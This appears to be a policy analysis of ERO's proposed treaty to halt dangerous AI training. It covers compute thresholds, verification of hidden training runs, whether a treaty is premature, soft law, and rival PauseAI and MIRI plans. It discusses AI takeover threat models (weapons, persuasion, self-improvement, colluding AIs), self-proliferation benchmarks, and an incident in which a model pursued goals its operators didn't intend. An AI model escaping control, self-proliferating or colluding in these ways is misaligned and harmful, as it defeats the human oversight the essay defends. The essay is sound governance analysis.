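Dube (2009) confirmed that the goal exists in *White Paper on Options for Risk Metrics for New Reactors*, a staff paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and noted that the Commission had refused to tighten it to 1 in 100,000 for advanced designs. The same paper gave 1 in 50,000 as the average *estimated* risk of core damage at operating pressurised-water reactors. *Safety and Operational Benefits of Risk-Informed Initiatives* (2008), from the power industry's research institute, EPRI, gave about the same average for the American industry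 as a whole. Barten may therefore have mistaken an estimate of the risk for a limit on it.

Core damage is also a poor comparison for losing control of AI. A damaged core usually stays inside its containment building, and the Commission wants containment to fail in fewer than one in ten such accidents. The closer equivalent is a large release of radioactivity, for which Dube gave a goal of less than 1 in a million a year. That is 20 times as strict as Barten's limit, and even a large release would not threaten humanity. If loss of control killed all eight billion people, a risk of 1 in 50,000 would amount to 160,000 expected deaths a year. The limit also applies to each model separately, so a hundred models with independent risks, all at the limit, would carry a combined risk of about 0.2% a year, or nearly 10% over fifty years.

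A stricter limit would be easy to write into the treaty, but no lab could show that it had met even the present one. Reactor engineers can base their estimates on the failure records of valves, generators and other parts. Even so, the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, warned in *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009) that the calculations could be too uncertain to show whether a reactor met much tighter limits, and thought this was already a problem to some degree with the existing ones. The group was arguing against stricter rules, but experience supports its doubts about precision. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years, and 11 had suffered serious core damage, or about one for every 1,300 reactor-years. That count includes older designs and many countries, so it doesn't directly test the American estimates, but it is a reason to be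 wary of them. AI developers have no comparable failure records, and they don't know all the ways a model might escape control.

### How fast the threshold would have to fall

The compute threshold has to fall as training methods improve, as Barten and Meindertsma recognised in 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if the AISIs chose a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with 36 times less computation (6 × 6), so the limit would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

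Sixfold is a high estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six, and at twofold the limit would only have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses about 3.2, which would put the limit at roughly 10²⁴, but that rate comes from the falling price of running models rather than training them. After two years, the highest and lowest estimates lead to limits that differ ninefold.

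The gains are also uneven over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at the scale of 2023 models, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. A fixed yearly cut would be too strict in years with little progress and too lenient after the kind of breakthrough Barten feared. Frequent reviews would help. Miotti and Wasil proposed at least one a year, while other researchers wanted one every couple of months. At sixfold annual progress, an unrevised limit is about a third too high after two months and six times too high after a year.

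However, the threshold only has to stay below the compute needed to train a dangerous model, even if it misses some models as good as ones it caught before. If loss of control first became possible at 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁵ would be a hundred times lower, and sixfold progress a year would close that gap in about two and a half years. Nobody knows the real starting point, so a low threshold mainly gives more time before a dangerous model could be trained under the limit.

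Judging by recent models, the margin may be smaller than people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A threshold of 10²⁶, as in Biden's order, would have missed these models. It is unclear how many of them a threshold of 10²⁵ would have caught, because many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

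In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. One commenter replied that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, and that everything depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Another thought hidden projects would be easier than the designers of one such plan had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Both could be right, because a treaty could still catch the first dangerous model but leave little time before smaller, hidden projects caught up.

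A limit on what training achieves, rather than on the computation it uses, would not need this correction. Kaplan was responding to such an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. This is an if-then commitment between companies. But Kaplan pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. The AISIs would face a similar question about their own threshold, since researchers disagree over whether to count computation after pretraining.

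### Catching a hidden training run

Barten wrote that once the most powerful states had signed, each would have an interest in checking the others. A reader asked how they would do this. Scholefield and colleagues answered with four kinds of verification. The most feasible is to track chips through customs and financial records. The next is to look for data centres remotely, using satellites, infrared images and data on electricity use. On-site inspections are harder. Chips that report their own location or activity are harder still, because they need more research and states might have to refit or replace the chips already in use.

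The easier methods mostly find chips and buildings without revealing what the chips are doing. A data centre that serves chatbot users could look much like one that is training a forbidden model. To tell them apart, a state would probably need inspectors, special hardware or honest records from the operator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the treaty would include something similar. Scholefield and colleagues suggested that an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

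Records alone would be easy to falsify. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use all their computing power. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, under which companies would have a strong reason to cheat, but argue that tougher audits could keep the error small. Their method starts with companies that keep logs, so it doesn't cover undeclared sites.

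States would also have to trust each other's test results. For security reasons, an AISI may be able to closely examine only the models that companies develop in its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's word that an American model was safe, and vice versa. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state in question would be responsible for halting the work, but the provisions include no penalty for a state that refuses.

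## Is a binding treaty unrealistic or premature?

Two serious objections to ERO's proposal are that even a well-designed treaty does nothing if no state signs it, and that states have little reason to sign if the danger is decades away. Other campaigners think such a treaty would be too weak, because it lets companies keep developing AI until someone finds the danger.

### Turbojets in 1920

When Barten proposed the treaty in TIME, he quoted the best-known version of the view that such measures are premature. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared the debate on existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Nobody had built a turbojet in 1920, so an engineer who wanted to make one safe would have had no engine to test and no accidents to study. On this view, governments that regulate now are writing rules for a machine they can't describe, and will probably hold back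 useful technology. Barten gave LeCun some support by conceding in the same article that all existing AI was far below the danger level.

Barten replied that a breakthrough might leave only a few months to act. He gave no evidence for that figure, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because treaties are slow. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, point out that states created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and gave it substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Even with five years' warning about AI, a treaty that took eleven would come too late. LeCun's comparison also fits a conditional treaty worse than it fits a pause, because governments in 1920 could have agreed on who would be allowed to ground a turbojet without being able to specify a safe one.

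The comparison is also weaker now than when it was made. On 29 November 2026, the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Companies already use AI to develop AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding pay in shares.

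There have also been accidents to study. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, an early case of dangerous capability combined with loss of control. The paper uses "loss of control" for a model that pursues goals its operators didn't intend, which is much less severe than the takeover ERO fears.

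The British institute is one of the bodies that would decide when to halt training under ERO's treaty. Its letter suggests that developers of more capable models couldn't meet the stricter reading of that treaty, which would require them to prove safety first. None of this proves that any model is close to a takeover.

### What TakeOverBench can measure

Barten, posting as Otto (2026), explained in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* that ERO and PauseAI's website collects scores on existing tests of dangerous capabilities, based on a list that Toby Shevlane and other researchers published in 2023. TakeOverBench links these capabilities to four ways AI might take over: with weapons of mass destruction, by persuasion, by improving itself, or through several AIs colluding. The weapons scenario requires seven capabilities, while self-improvement requires only skill at AI development.

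TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page showed these best scores around March 2026:

| Capability | Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, with added software |
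| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Hacking | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5, with crowd forecasts |
| Long-term planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 |

Most of these scores are the share of questions a model got right. When a reader of Barten's post asked whether 100% meant all the way to a takeover, Barten replied, "Not really," because nobody knows at what level of capability a takeover becomes possible.

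The planning score depends heavily on the choice of scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert. At launch, a score of 100% on TakeOverBench meant a model succeeded half the time on eight-hour tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that eight hours was too short for a takeover and said his organisation used 40 as a working lower bound. He later called this more of an initial guess at a warning threshold. The site switched to 40 hours within a week. Claude Opus 4.5's 12% therefore corresponds to tasks of about 4.8 hours, which would have been 60% on the old scale.

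The site also lacks a test for deception, which was on the 2023 list. All the models in its table date from 2025, and some of the scores were already 13 months old, so the table is of little use for judging the AI of late 2026. TakeOverBench can't settle whether a treaty is premature. Barten admitted that researchers lack both agreed red lines and reliable ways to measure them, and the treaty's testers would need both.

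### Treaties and soft law

Governments might refuse to sign a treaty even if they accept that the danger may be close. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick thought treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term because states take so long to negotiate and ratify them. They expected a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions like the one for climate change. It would begin with soft law (non-binding declarations, codes of conduct and standards), some of which might later become binding.

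Roberts and colleagues argued specifically against an "IAEA for AI". They thought AI posed too many different problems for one agency, changed too fast, and lacked a physical bottleneck like nuclear material. States had also agreed that nuclear weapons threatened their existence, but had reached no such agreement on AI.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to ERO's treaty, which covers only the largest models and gives most of the work to national institutes. Those models do have a bottleneck, in the supply of chips. Roberts and colleagues themselves accepted that an agreement between China, the EU and the US might be enough to deal with the key risks. Disagreement about the danger is a much bigger problem for ERO.

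Soft law has a weak record, however, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledged. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, yet the EU was moving to ban facial recognition while China allowed systems that recognise ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the proposed policy tools by early 2023, and the rest faced no consequences. This weakness would matter even more for a halt, because it is harder for a state to stop an expensive training run while a rival continues than to endorse fairness.

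Binding treaties often fail too. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 PNAS paper in which Steven Hoffman and others reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently succeeded. In other areas, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to help. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement, and reports that oversight and transparency mechanisms had no link with effectiveness.

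That is awkward for ERO, whose treaty consists largely of audits, reports and inspections. Scholefield and colleagues did draw a lesson from the finding. They considered trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, and described another group's plan for states to restrict trade in AI products with countries that an international body had not certified. But they left both incentives out of their own list of provisions. The treaty would be more credible with them. (An average over human rights, environmental and other treaties may also be a poor guide to two nuclear powers that each fear the other's AI, since both would want to use the inspections.)

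ERO answered the case for soft law by arguing that the risks are too severe, and cross borders too easily, to leave to voluntary norms. That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't make one easier to get. Scholefield and colleagues admitted that the public and policymakers might first have to change how they see risk, and that people may only respond after AI has done concrete harm. They therefore wanted companies to report harmful incidents, which would build support for a treaty.

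A possible compromise is a framework convention, in which states sign a broad treaty first and negotiate specific duties later, as they did on climate change. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, two legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, propose listing those later agreements in advance, with timelines, so that the treaty doesn't stay vague. The later agreements could include a conditional halt.

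### What governments and OpenAI have offered

Barten ended his 2024 article by suggesting that "perhaps a Trump government is exactly what is needed" to bring in China. He noted that Ivanka Trump seemed to see the urgency, that Elon Musk had warned about AI for years, and that Trump himself had expressed concern.

American policy then went the other way. The administration's 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, aimed to speed up innovation through deregulation and to export American technology, according to a Dutch government letter to parliament (2025). In September 2026, however, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is misleading, since the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence"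 as their term for AI in general, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Trump and Xi also agreed to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents. But Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*), while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In Shenzhen in November, the two agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

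Barten was right that a Trump government might talk to China about the subject. A channel for reporting incidents could be useful, since states need shared evidence before they can agree that AI has become too dangerous. But neither country's leader has promised to stop any training, and a president who wants to avoid regulation is unlikely to give an institute the power to halt American companies.

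Ministers in the Netherlands, ERO's home country, support binding international law on AI, but not the kind ERO proposes. In the same letter, dated 12 December 2025, they wanted as many countries as possible to join the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They proposed no pause, and mentioned AGI only as a goal in the race between the United States and China. Much of the letter is about making Dutch and European AI more competitive. ERO's treaty would need the major powers to sign it. In international talks on military AI, which the Netherlands has led, ministers admitted that the prospects for common norms were limited because those powers' interests diverged.

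Burnham shares more of ERO's worry. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control. He wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
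- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham's AI Security Institute is to draft standards for discussion. ERO would welcome most of this, but Burnham announced no compute threshold, no point at which training must stop and no penalties. He also didn't say that the compact would be legally binding.

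The common limits that OpenAI proposed the same month include points at which labs would have to stop, but they would rest on an agreement between companies instead of a treaty. OpenAI's leaders had gone further in 2023, when, as Klein and Patrick recall, Sam Altman and two colleagues proposed an IAEA for superintelligence.

### Would public support change this?

ERO expects politicians to act once enough voters know about the risk, and it has measured awareness through surveys on Prolific, an online panel. It asked 300 American adults fluent in English to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Respondents who named AI, robots or computers counted as aware. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which Barten wrote as Otto, put awareness at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025.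 A further survey in 2026 found 34%.

The question doesn't mention AI, so it can't prompt people to worry about AI. But Barten called the method rough and noticed that some answers contradicted each other. With 300 people, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way at the recent levels, so the rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, though the rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be.

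It is less clear that support follows awareness. According to PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, ERO also found that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66% while awareness rose from 7% to 15%. ERO would expect both to rise together. But if the 56% and 7% figures come from the same survey, a majority already wanted a pause when only 7% named AI as a cause of extinction. Even if everyone in that 7% supported a pause, they would account for only 7 of the 56 percentage points.

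So public support for a pause may lack urgency, since people can agree with one when a pollster asks and never think of it at an election. They may also want a pause for reasons other than the risk of extinction, such as protecting their jobs. Barten himself wrote in December 2025 that a majority for rules aimed specifically at preventing extinction was still unlikely. In Britain, PauseAI's page cites a YouGov poll in which over 60% supported a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, but Burnham has not proposed one.

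Talk of extinction may be a poor way to create urgency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. ERO's survey can't test this, because someone who names AI as a threat may still do nothing about it. ERO suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused much of the latest rise, which would mean that events are doing more than campaigners to change people's minds.

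### The case for stopping now

PauseAI and MIRI, by contrast, think the real danger is acting too late. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed an immediate halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wanted every UN member to sign a treaty, but thought individual countries, above all the United States, could start at once.

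PauseAI warned that model evaluations alone were not enough. This is its most important difference from ERO, whose treaty depends on testers noticing the danger in time. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, likewise doubted that evaluations were mature enough for if-then commitments.

However, PauseAI's plan would be far-reaching. An international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size. PauseAI gave the example of a billion parameters (weights), while GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. In the longer term, PauseAI would also consider limiting the publication of better training methods and the development of faster chips.

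MIRI's researchers have proposed a stricter, more detailed treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and monitors training above 10²² FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect many universities and small companies. States would also ban research into more efficient training, because it would undermine the limit. The halt could last for decades.

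Like Swoboda and colleagues, they doubt that governments would get a reliable warning. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce, because chips spread and states may build secret data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control the computers that could run it, in addition to those that could train the next one.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, so they would build up to it in stages, starting with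 transparency and trust-building between states, which is roughly where Burnham and the Trump–Xi dialogue are now.

But by their own reasoning, even this treaty may come too late. They warned that limits on training would no longer be enough once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, because it could find more efficient methods to offset the hardware limits. Judging by the British institute's letter, companies have already started handing that research over to AI.
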